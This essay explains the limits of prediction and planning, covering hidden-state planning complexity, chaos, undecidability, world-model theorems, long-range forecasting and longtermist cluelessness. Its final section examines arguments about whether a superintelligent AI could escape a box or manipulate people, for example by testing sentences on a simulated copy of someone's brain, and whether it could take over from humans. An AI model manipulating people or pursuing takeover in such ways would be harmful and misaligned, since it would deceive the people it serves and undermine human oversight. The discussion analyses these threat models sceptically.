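An agent may know a system's rules but not the probabilities they imply, or know those probabilities but not the best policy. Suppose a doctor treats a patient for ten weeks and chooses between two drugs each week. The patient is severely ill, mildly ill or well. Drug A has a 30% chance of curing a severe case and a 90% chance of curing a mild one. Drug B has an 80% chance of making a severe case mild and does nothing for a mild one. Otherwise the condition stays the same, and a patient who is well stays well.

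These are all the rules, but the doctor still has to combine the probabilities over ten weeks to find the chance that a particular treatment plan works. To find the best plan, she also has to compare that plan with the alternatives.

Even with a correct model, outcome probabilities can be hard to calculate. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* examines agents that see only part of a system's state and follow a policy with a short description. It proves that calculating such a policy's average reward is as hard as any problem of deciding whether more than half of a huge set of cases meet an easily checked condition. A short policy can still respond differently to every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

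Estimating a policy's chance of success takes much less computation than calculating it exactly. An agent that simulates the policy 10,000 times and counts the successes will typically get within half a percentage point of the true value. That is accurate enough to choose between plans with 60% and 80% chances of success, but not to measure a one-in-a-billion risk.

### Why hidden conditions make planning hard

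If the doctor can see the patient's condition, she can find the best policy by working backwards, as the gambler with a deadline did. This method is called dynamic programming. In the last week, drug A is at least as good as drug B in every condition, and it gives a chance of ending well of 1 for a patient who is already well, 0.9 for a mild case and 0.3 for a severe one. The doctor uses these numbers to choose for the week before. For a severe case, the two drugs give

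drug A: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

drug B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

She should therefore start with drug B, although it cannot cure a severe case by itself. In general, if V_t(s) is the best chance of success from condition s in week t, then

V_t(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

where the sum covers every condition s′ that could follow. With three conditions and ten weeks, the doctor makes 30 choices, one at a time.

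Now suppose she cannot see the condition and can only check each week whether the patient has a fever, which is an unreliable sign. Her choice should then depend on the whole record of fevers. A complete plan specifies one choice for the first week, two for the second (one for each possible reading), four for the third and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 choices

Each choice has two options, so there are 2¹⁰²³, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, possible policies.

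The doctor doesn't have to test them all. She can still work backwards, but through histories of drugs and fever readings instead of conditions. For each history, she works out how likely each condition is and which drug is best. Each week adds one of four combinations of drug and reading to a history, so the number of histories roughly quadruples each week.

| Length of treatment | Choices if the condition is visible | Histories to consider if it is hidden |
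|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 30 | 349,525 |
| 20 weeks | 60 | 370 billion |
| 50 weeks | 150 | 4 × 10²⁹ |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this kind of growth probably can't be avoided in general. A problem is in the class P if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. It is in PSPACE if the memory needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, however long the computation takes. Planning a fixed number of steps with a hidden state is in PSPACE because a computer can explore the histories one at a time and reuse the same memory.

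Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including all those in NP. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved even that P and NP differ. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even an agent with unlimited time to prepare most likely cannot condense the best policy into instructions that are quick to follow.

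Without observations, the problem is only NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. A ten-week plan then lists one drug for each week, and there are 1,024 such plans. Observations can improve the patient's chances, but they make the best plan harder to find.

When an agent can see the state, planning is easy only if there are few enough states to go through. A factory with 100 machines, each either working or broken, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, although an engineer could describe it on one page. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that for systems with such compact descriptions, the best policy can be provably impossible to compute in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

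### Planning without a deadline

Suppose the doctor can continue treatment for as long as she likes and wants to know whether any plan gives a better than 90% chance of a cure. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon) proves that such questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them correctly, however long it runs. The result applies when there is no fixed limit on the number of steps and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

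A computer can try longer and longer plans and will eventually find a good enough one if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, because each extra week produces new histories and new probabilities for the hidden condition.

According to *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014), an algorithm can still decide some simpler questions, such as whether any policy can reach a goal state. The answer depends on which states are possible after each history, not on their exact probabilities, and a finite system has only finitely many sets of possible states.

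An agent that cares less about later rewards can also avoid the difficulty by accepting a small error. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the steps after the first 100 carry about 0.003% of the total weight. The agent can ignore the later steps and plan only for the first 100, a problem that is decidable but may still be very hard.

### When the exact starting state is not enough

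Prediction alone can be undecidable, even in a system without chance. In a chaotic system, by contrast, the obstacle is measurement. Each step of the doubling rule moves the starting number's binary digits one place to the left, so someone who knew every digit could predict any later step by reading further along the row.

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, designed systems whose long-term behaviour can't always be predicted, even from every digit of the starting state. At each step, the rule reads a few digits around the point, replaces them, and shifts the whole row left or right depending on the digits it read. One of Moore's rules changes 1.10 to 0.11 and shifts the row one place left. If all the other digits are zeros, this restores the original row, so the system repeats this step forever. Other starting rows lead to far more complicated behaviour.

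Such rules can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Working out whether the system will ever reach a certain state can therefore be as hard as working out whether a program will ever stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a new program that reads the text of any program, determines whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

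Moore showed that a single ball bouncing between curved mirrors could follow such rules. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes the design as a pinball machine with an opening at the bottom. No procedure can determine, for every bumper arrangement and starting position, whether the ball will ever leave. The long-run averages that forecasters can usually fall back on in a chaotic system may also be impossible to compute.

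The machine works only if the ball's position can store infinitely many digits. Real measurements have finitely many digits and real objects have finitely many parts, so some researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine think undecidability has little practical importance. Other physicists reply that infinite models are essential for understanding the real world, as when climate scientists treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. Moore called the 1990 designs "somewhat contrived", but thought it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity could show similar complexity.

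The result matters less to an agent with a deadline. Whether the ball will leave within a million bounces is decidable, because a computer that knows the ball's exact starting state can simulate those bounces. Someone who only wants to keep the ball inside can close the opening without predicting anything.

### Systems with no shortcut

Simulating a system step by step can take too long even when the question is only what will happen by a fixed time. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome always takes almost as many steps as the process itself. An idealised planet's orbit is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position at any future date without tracing the orbit in between.

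Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from the present colours of the cell and its neighbours. Some rules produce repeating patterns that are easy to extend, but others produce patterns that seem to be predictable only by following every step. An agent can therefore know the rule completely and still need a lot of computation to predict the outcome.

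Wolfram argues that almost all behaviour that looks complex has no easy theory. That is a much stronger claim than the examples alone can support, since failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none. Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata* that one family of systems, made up of identical simple machines under a shared central rule, divides sharply into those that are easy to predict and those that are hard. The difference depends on whether the central rule treats the machines' possible states as interchangeable.

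Irreducibility limits how many steps a forecaster can skip, but a computer that simulates each step a million times faster than it happens can still produce a forecast well before the outcome. Choosing a plan takes more computation, because the agent may need to simulate each option separately. In the time the real process takes to run once, this computer could test about a million plans, enough to cover every combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions. Testing every combination of 40 decisions would take about a million times as long.

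### Hard in theory, manageable in practice

If a kind of problem is provably hard, every method struggles with some cases, but those may not be the cases anyone needs to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that software now solves, or nearly solves, many practical cases of NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. He adds in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that this would still be true if P and NP differ. If they turned out to be equal, the method that showed it might be too slow to use.

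In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm with the best proven speed simply tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. If the refutation holds, many proofs that other problems are hard lose their basis, but this algorithm doesn't make those problems any easier to solve in practice.

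An agent may also settle for a good plan instead of the best one. A courier with 100 stops can visit them in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders. If she divides the city into ten districts of ten stops, each district has only 3.6 million orders, and a computer can easily check all 36 million. The resulting route will usually be somewhat longer than the best one. In the medical example, many histories imply nearly the same probabilities for the patient's condition, so a computer can treat those histories as one and skip most of the calculation.

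But shortcuts like these don't come with a general guarantee. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for several kinds of planning with hidden states, no fast method can always come within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best result, unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong. A fast method may still do well on the problems it is used for in practice.

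An agent can sometimes avoid hard problems. Pinball experts trap the ball so they don't have to predict a long series of bounces. A doctor who orders a reliable test can see the patient's condition, which reduces a 50-week treatment from 4 × 10²⁹ histories to 150 choices. This works less well against an opponent who chooses the problem. Designers of encryption, for example, look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, not just the worst one.

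### Models that leave things out

A model that is too detailed to compute with may contain far more detail than the agent needs. Two models are value-equivalent for an agent if each policy it is considering earns the same average reward under both. The agent can use the simpler one, even if it is useless for predicting anything else. MuZero, a game-playing AI system, learns a model with a similar aim. Clawdemy's *Summary*, a teaching page on planning, explains that MuZero's model predicts rewards, the value of positions and good moves instead of what the system will observe next.

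One of the critics in the pinball debate gave an extreme example in which an agent has two actions. The first leads to an environment so chaotic that nobody can predict even its next step, and the second always earns the largest possible reward. The agent should always take the second action and doesn't need to know anything about the chaotic environment.

If the safe action earned only 60 points out of a possible 100, the agent would need to know a little more. Suppose the unpredictable environment gives 0 or 100 points with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The average is 50, so the safe action is still better, and a model that replaced the environment with a coin toss would be value-equivalent to a perfect one. But if a skilled agent could earn 80 points there, the coin-toss model would lead it to take the safe 60 instead.

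Boettiger's fishery manager could likewise choose the best policy with a model that forecast badly.

### What a general agent must know

An agent can leave less out of its model as it takes on more goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent which is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model consists of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

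The theorem concerns an agent that sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change and in which it can get from any state to any other. Its goals may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

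√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. An experimenter could let it choose between the goal that the door opens on at most 30 of 100 presses and the goal that it opens on more than 30. A competent robot will tend to pick the goal it is more likely to achieve. By repeating the choice with other thresholds and seeing where the robot switches, the experimenter learns roughly how often the button opens the door.

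For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 reveals the probability to within about 0.075. With n = 10,001, this error bound shrinks to about 0.0075. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the expected rate as they learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to recover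 a model.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception, because it may choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. For example, it will press the button that opens the door more often, whether the two buttons work 90% and 20% of the time or 60% and 50%.

The theorem is also more demanding than the older "good regulator" theorem, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that any fixed rule for choosing actions counts as a model under the older theorem, even one that prescribes the same action in every state. Someone who always presses a button that turns the lamp on follows such a rule and needs no model of the lamp.

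Value-equivalent models and the 2025 theorem are compatible because they concern agents with different ranges of goals. The agent with a safe action needs no model of the chaotic environment as long as it has only one goal. If it is also asked to bring about particular states in that environment, it has to learn what its actions do there. The theorem still requires only the probabilities for the next step, not a long forecast. If a fair coin toss determines the next state, a model that gives each outcome a probability of one half is perfect.

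Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can, in principle, be used to find a good policy for any well-defined goal. Their theorem doesn't cover how much computation this takes. For example, an attacker who knows exactly how a file's encryption works has a perfect model of it, but still can't open the file because finding the key would take too much computation.

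## Must an agent see far ahead to shape the distant future?

To pursue many different goals, an agent must know what its actions lead to next, but it may not need to know what happens many steps later. A captain can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage because she can change course whenever a new forecast arrives. Shaping events centuries away is harder because whoever makes the plan won't be there to correct it.

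### Adjusting as new forecasts arrive

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, compared the value of accurate forecasts at different distances. Their model concerns a planner whose surroundings keep changing, such as a firm that adjusts its staff to demand. In each period there is a best number of staff, θ, which the firm can estimate but not influence. The firm chooses a number X and loses

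½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first part is the cost of having the wrong number of staff. The second is the cost of changing the number of staff, and α sets how expensive changes are. Because the change is squared, hiring ten people at once costs 50α, while hiring one person in each of ten periods costs 5α in total. A firm that learns early about a rise in demand can spread out its hiring, so long-range forecasts seem valuable.

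But the firm also gets a new forecast of every future period in each period. Millner and Heyen measure a forecast's accuracy by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. In their model, the precisions of successive forecasts add up. Let λ be the precision of the firm's own estimate of demand three periods from now, and let τ₃, τ₂ and τ₁ be the precisions of forecasts made three, two and one periods ahead. By the time the firm has to meet that demand, its estimate has a precision of

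λ + τ₃ + τ₂ + τ₁

A poor forecast three periods ahead does little harm if the later ones are good.

The firm's best policy is a weighted average of its previous choice and its estimates of θ for the present and all future periods. Suppose the firm counts each period's losses 5% less than those of the period before, and the adjustment cost α is 3. Millner and Heyen consider this cost fairly large, since the firm then follows only about a tenth of the variation in θ. The previous choice gets 58% of the weight, the estimate for the current period 19%, the next period 11% and the one after 6%. The estimates for all periods ten or more steps ahead together get about 0.1%.

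To value the forecasts themselves, Millner and Heyen first looked at each distance separately. Let R be the value of a small gain in precision m periods ahead, relative to the same gain one period ahead. Then

R = β^(m−1) × (1/φ)^(m−1) × (1 − (a²β)^m) / (1 − a²β)

Here β is the discount factor (0.95 in the example), a is the weight on the previous choice (0.58), and φ is at most 1 and is smaller when uncertainty grows faster with distance. Discounting makes distant forecasts less valuable, but they gain value because there is more uncertainty to remove and because an early warning improves every decision until the event arrives. With φ = 0.9, a small gain in precision ten periods ahead is worth about 2.4 times as much as the same gain one period ahead.

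This calculation leaves out the later forecasts of the same event. To include them, Millner and Heyen gave the planner a fixed amount of precision to divide among forecasts at all distances. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment costs were very large. Accurate short-range forecasts correct the mistakes in long-range ones before the event arrives.

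In this budget, precision takes the same resources at every distance, which may not be true for real forecasters. Millner and Heyen point out that better measurements of present conditions can often improve short-range forecasts, while long-range forecasts may need new science.

### When nobody can adjust later

The result depends on being able to change course. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a research summary from the American Economic Association, contrasts Millner and Heyen's planner with farmers, who must choose their crops at the start of the season and cannot switch a few months later if the weather is bad.

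Suppose the firm in the example had to choose its number of staff once and keep it forever. The best choice would be an average of its estimates for all periods, with each period weighted 5% less than the one before. Periods ten or more steps ahead would carry 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the weight, compared with 0.1% for the firm that can adjust. An agent making an irreversible choice, such as whether to let a species die out, may need to look far ahead to choose well.

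The model also assumes that the planner cannot affect the environment. Millner and Heyen think this assumption suits a town's decisions about adapting to climate change, but not the world's decision about how much greenhouse gas to emit.

An agent that won't be there to adjust its plan has a similar problem even if its successors can, because they may use their short-range forecasts, however good, to pursue other aims. Suppose a woman leaves money to found a school and trusts each generation of trustees to run it as she wished. If each generation of 25 years has a 90% chance of keeping to her aims, the chance that all of them do so for 400 years is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Over a thousand years it is about 1.5%.

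### Unknown effects that cancel and unknown effects that don't

Even small acts have effects that long outlast the agent, because they change who meets whom and which people come to exist. The philosopher James Lenman used this to object to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences make it right or wrong. His point, as *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) puts it, is that people have almost no idea what the actual consequences of their actions will be.

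Greaves (2016) replies in *Cluelessness* that many of these unknown effects make no difference to what an agent should expect. Helping an old woman across the road might lead, through a chain of accidents, to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her could just as plausibly lead to the same dictator. The probability of the dictator is therefore the same either way, and the helper can decide based on the foreseeable effects. Like someone who opens a window and may affect next year's rain, the helper can influence the distant outcome but not control it.

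Greaves calls such cases simple. In complex cases, the agent has specific reasons to expect both good and bad lasting effects, and those reasons don't balance neatly. A charity that protects children from malaria, for example, may also change a country's population, economy and politics for generations, in some ways for the better and in others for the worse.

Suppose the charity's immediate benefit is worth 100 units, and its later effects will be worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If the evidence makes the good result exactly 50% likely, the later effects cancel out on average and the expected total is 100. But if the evidence supports any probability from 40% to 60%, the expected total could be anywhere from −100 to 300. To know that the programme does more good than harm on average, the donor would need to establish that the good result is more than 45% likely.

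*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Small differences in probability can matter a lot here. If the later effects are worth a million units instead of 1,000, a probability of 50.01% instead of 50% adds 200 units, which is twice the immediate benefit. The simple cases therefore avoid cluelessness only if the probabilities match almost perfectly. Such a match is plausible for effects beyond the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, but less plausible for effects on laws, populations or beliefs, which may keep some trace of what caused them.

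### Events that cancel an effect

The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody choosing rationally would rely on a forecast of more than a few centuries. Tarsney (2023) models this kind of doubt in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future.

Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a lasting better state. Such an attempt is worthwhile only if the state is much better than the alternative and the agent can make it more likely. The better state must also last once it begins, and the alternative must be one that would have lasted otherwise. If campaigners get a pesticide banned, for example, the effect of their work ends when a later government lifts the ban, or when the government would have banned the pesticide without them.

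In the model, outside events of both kinds happen at an average rate of r per year, and the first one cancels the effect. The probability that the effect survives for t years is

e^(−rt)

| Chance of cancellation per year | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.0045% | practically nothing |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
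| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If an effect has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 100 years on average, so an agent gains little by thinking about what happens after a few centuries.

Tarsney uses the model to compare spending a million dollars on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing threats to humanity's survival. He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if everyone worked only on reducing those threats for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. By the measure introduced earlier, the donor has that much control over whether humanity survives the millennium.

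If people stay on Earth and continue to enjoy about 6 billion years of healthy life per year, the expected benefit after the first thousand years is roughly

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹) / r = 0.00012 / r

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.0000012% per year, or about one cancelling event every 80 million years. If the donation instead raises the chance of survival by 10⁻¹⁰, and the future contains 100 times as much healthy life per year, r only has to be below 0.6% per year. Neither set of numbers is absurd, but the thresholds differ by a factor of 500,000.

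The result also changes if people eventually settle other stars, because the amount of life at stake then grows with the cube of time. In that case, under Tarsney's pessimistic assumptions about the donation, r only has to be below about 0.0135% per year.

Not knowing r, the share of an effect lost each year, makes the far future matter more. Suppose an agent thinks r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After a thousand years, almost nothing is left in the first case and 90% in the second. The agent should average these surviving shares, which gives an expected share of 45%. Averaging the rates instead would give 0.505%, at which only 0.6% of the effect would be left.

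Tarsney therefore finds that an agent who simply maximises expected value should probably favour the far future. Even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million per year, donating to reduce threats does about 47 times as much expected good as donating to public health. But Tarsney worries that the advantage may come almost entirely from outcomes with a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people doubt that anyone should base a decision on such small chances.

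Tarsney also concludes that the main obstacle to improving the far future is a lack of knowledge, not a lack of power. An ordinary person who knew the probability of every result of every possible course of action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. However, that person would also need an enormous amount of computation to find the right book.

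### States that resist cancellation

Some states, most clearly extinction, are much harder to cancel than others. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, but Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that this happens at a rate of no more than one in a million per year. Someone who prevents humanity's extinction may therefore make a very long-lasting difference without predicting anything people do afterwards. On the pinball table with two separate chambers, a player who guides the ball into the left one is in a similar position.

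Extinction is permanent, but the effect of preventing it also depends on how long humanity would survive afterward. If humanity then faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, only 37% of the effect is left after a thousand years. Some people expect this risk to fall once humanity gets through the present period. Tarsney thinks this is plausible but speculative, since most of the threats that worry people today were hardly imaginable a century ago.

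The agent must also judge that survival will be better than extinction on average. Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being good, worth +1 per year, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −1 per year. The average is 0.2, so preventing extinction is worth a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. If the chances were even, it would be worth nothing. An agent could then control whether humanity survives and still be clueless, in Greaves's complex sense, about whether its action improves the future.

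Institutions can last because they correct themselves. A constitution may have courts that notice violations and a procedure for amending it when circumstances change. Its founders don't need to foresee the problems of later centuries if they leave behind people who will deal with them after the founders are gone. Such an institution combines Millner and Heyen's flexible planning with Tarsney's lasting effect.

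Founders also need a lot of knowledge at the start. They have to make the rules strong enough to resist people who want to overthrow them, and flexible enough to survive new conditions. Tarsney suggests that some features of institutions or values may become locked in after a certain time, but that people may not understand societies well enough to know which. Tarsney also expects institutional reforms to be easier to undo than extinction, and more likely to happen later without the agent's help, so r is probably higher for them.

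Lasting effects are easy to achieve when nothing important depends on them. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years, and that it would not have been there otherwise. Laws and customs are harder to preserve because people have reasons to change them.

### How well do people forecast decades ahead?

An agent that relies on a lasting state still has to forecast how long that state will last. There is little evidence on how well people make such forecasts. In *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy examined past forecasts of ten years or more and could learn little from them. Many were too vague to check, the data needed to check others were hard to find, and forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were.

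*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided these problems by using forecasts that Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of 21 states or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 people answered the same kind of question about 21 candidates and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Fifteen of the 47 nuclear forecasters and 9 of the 34 border forecasters were counted as specialists because they had worked professionally on the topic.

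The table gives the average Brier penalty, which is 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The last column shows the penalty for always forecasting the true share of cases that changed, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always announcing that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
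| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did well even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country declared nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders, which by 25 years were only slightly better than predicting the long-run frequency.

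These results probably make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The samples were small, and the nuclear results depend on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The scores also depend on the one course of events that happened. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18%. The specialists scored better because no one did, but the same forecasts would have scored worse than the others' if someone had.

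Forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. A 1% chance per year comes to about 63% over a century, leaving the 37% chance of no event in Tarsney's model. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. Someone who makes this mistake about events that would cancel an action's effects will expect those effects to last longer than they do.

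Good forecasts of this kind could still help an agent identify possible actions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' nuclear forecasts. These include whether alliances or treaties could calm a country's fears and whether sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. The questions concern the effects of actions, but the study tested only whether the forecasts came true, not whether the actions would have worked.

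A 25-year record is also short compared with the periods in Tarsney's model. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.01% chance of ending each year. The state has a 78% chance of lasting 25 years at the higher rate and a 99.75% chance at the lower, so seeing it last that long raises the observer's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%. Watching 100 similar institutions for 25 years would be far more informative, since about 22 would end at the higher rate and probably none at the lower. Historians can look for such samples among constitutions or religions, but they have only one case for the survival of humanity.

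## What follows for what advanced AI could predict and bring about?

A very capable AI could measure more, calculate faster and build better models than people can. In their essay on chaos, Heninger and Johnson question whether these advantages would overcome most of the obstacles described so far. They imagine a superintelligence with as much intelligence, memory and computing power as anyone likes, but still bound by the laws of physics. They argue that even this system would be little better than people at some tasks that matter.

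### The argument for low ceilings

The argument depends on headroom, which is the gap between human performance at a task and the best possible performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which belongs to the same investigation as the essay, compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Planning a pinball shot with many bounces also has almost none, because it is too hard for any intelligence, though critics noted that experts avoid such shots.

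If chaos affects human behaviour too, some stories about dangerous AI become implausible. AI Impacts describes one in which people keep an AI in a sealed box and talk to it. The AI tells one of them something that slightly changes their tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. It also concedes that few people's worries rest on such a plan.

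The claim about the brain matters more. AI Impacts concludes that wherever the brain's activity is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less than a second. But the horizon formula shows that a one-second limit is a little too strict. If errors grow by a factor of e every half second and the copy starts with an error a billion times smaller than the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast lasts 0.5 × ln(10⁹), or about 10 seconds, which is still far too short for most schemes.

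This would rule out manipulating someone by copying their brain, trying thousands of sentences on the copy and then saying whichever one worked best. It doesn't make people unpredictable in general. For example, someone asked for their name will usually give it. AI Impacts suggests several reasons why people can still be predictable. The relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically at the time, chaotic activity may have steady statistics, and people can use their own similar brains to guess what others will do. The best possible model of a person might then be a set of good rules of thumb, and the ceiling on manipulation might be fairly low. AI Impacts proposed checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but had not done so.

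### Is intelligence less useful for long-term goals?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related argument about planning. They accept that AI may come to far exceed people in many fields, and that some AI systems may pursue goals over years. But they doubt that such systems would defeat humanity, because people will have AI too. They consider a contest between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI systems for short-term tasks, such as writing software or designing bridges.

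Barak and Edelman picture two firms, one with a human chief executive advised by AI and supported by AI engineers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. If an adviser recommended selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human could check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it could find strategies that nobody could check along the way, like a chess move that can be justified only by searching an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies rarely work in real life, because companies and countries are too unpredictable. In their view, a sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple one over short horizons, but over longer horizons both end up relying on the same rough averages.

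As evidence, they cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that matched Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests to their later jobs.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
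| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They don't think companies are choosing badly, since firms that pay executives so much have a strong incentive to look for better ones.

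AI Impacts objects that the scores have another explanation. Chief executives may need qualities such as charisma as well as intelligence, and a board that looks for both will get less of each. Suppose an executive's results depend equally on ten unrelated qualities, one of which is intelligence. The best of 1,000 candidates will on average be only about one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence, because hardly anyone is outstanding in everything. The scores would then look much like the Swedish ones, even though more intelligence would always improve an executive's results.

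Part of the table also doesn't fit the theory well. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range, yet executives of the largest firms score higher than those of the smallest. Larger firms may attract cleverer candidates, but then the scores reflect who gets hired as much as what the work requires. A commenter on the essay also doubted its division of jobs. Scientists may follow a plan for decades, as when Richard Hamilton outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

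AI Impacts accepts that each further gain in intelligence may be worth less in a chaotic system. But it considers Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

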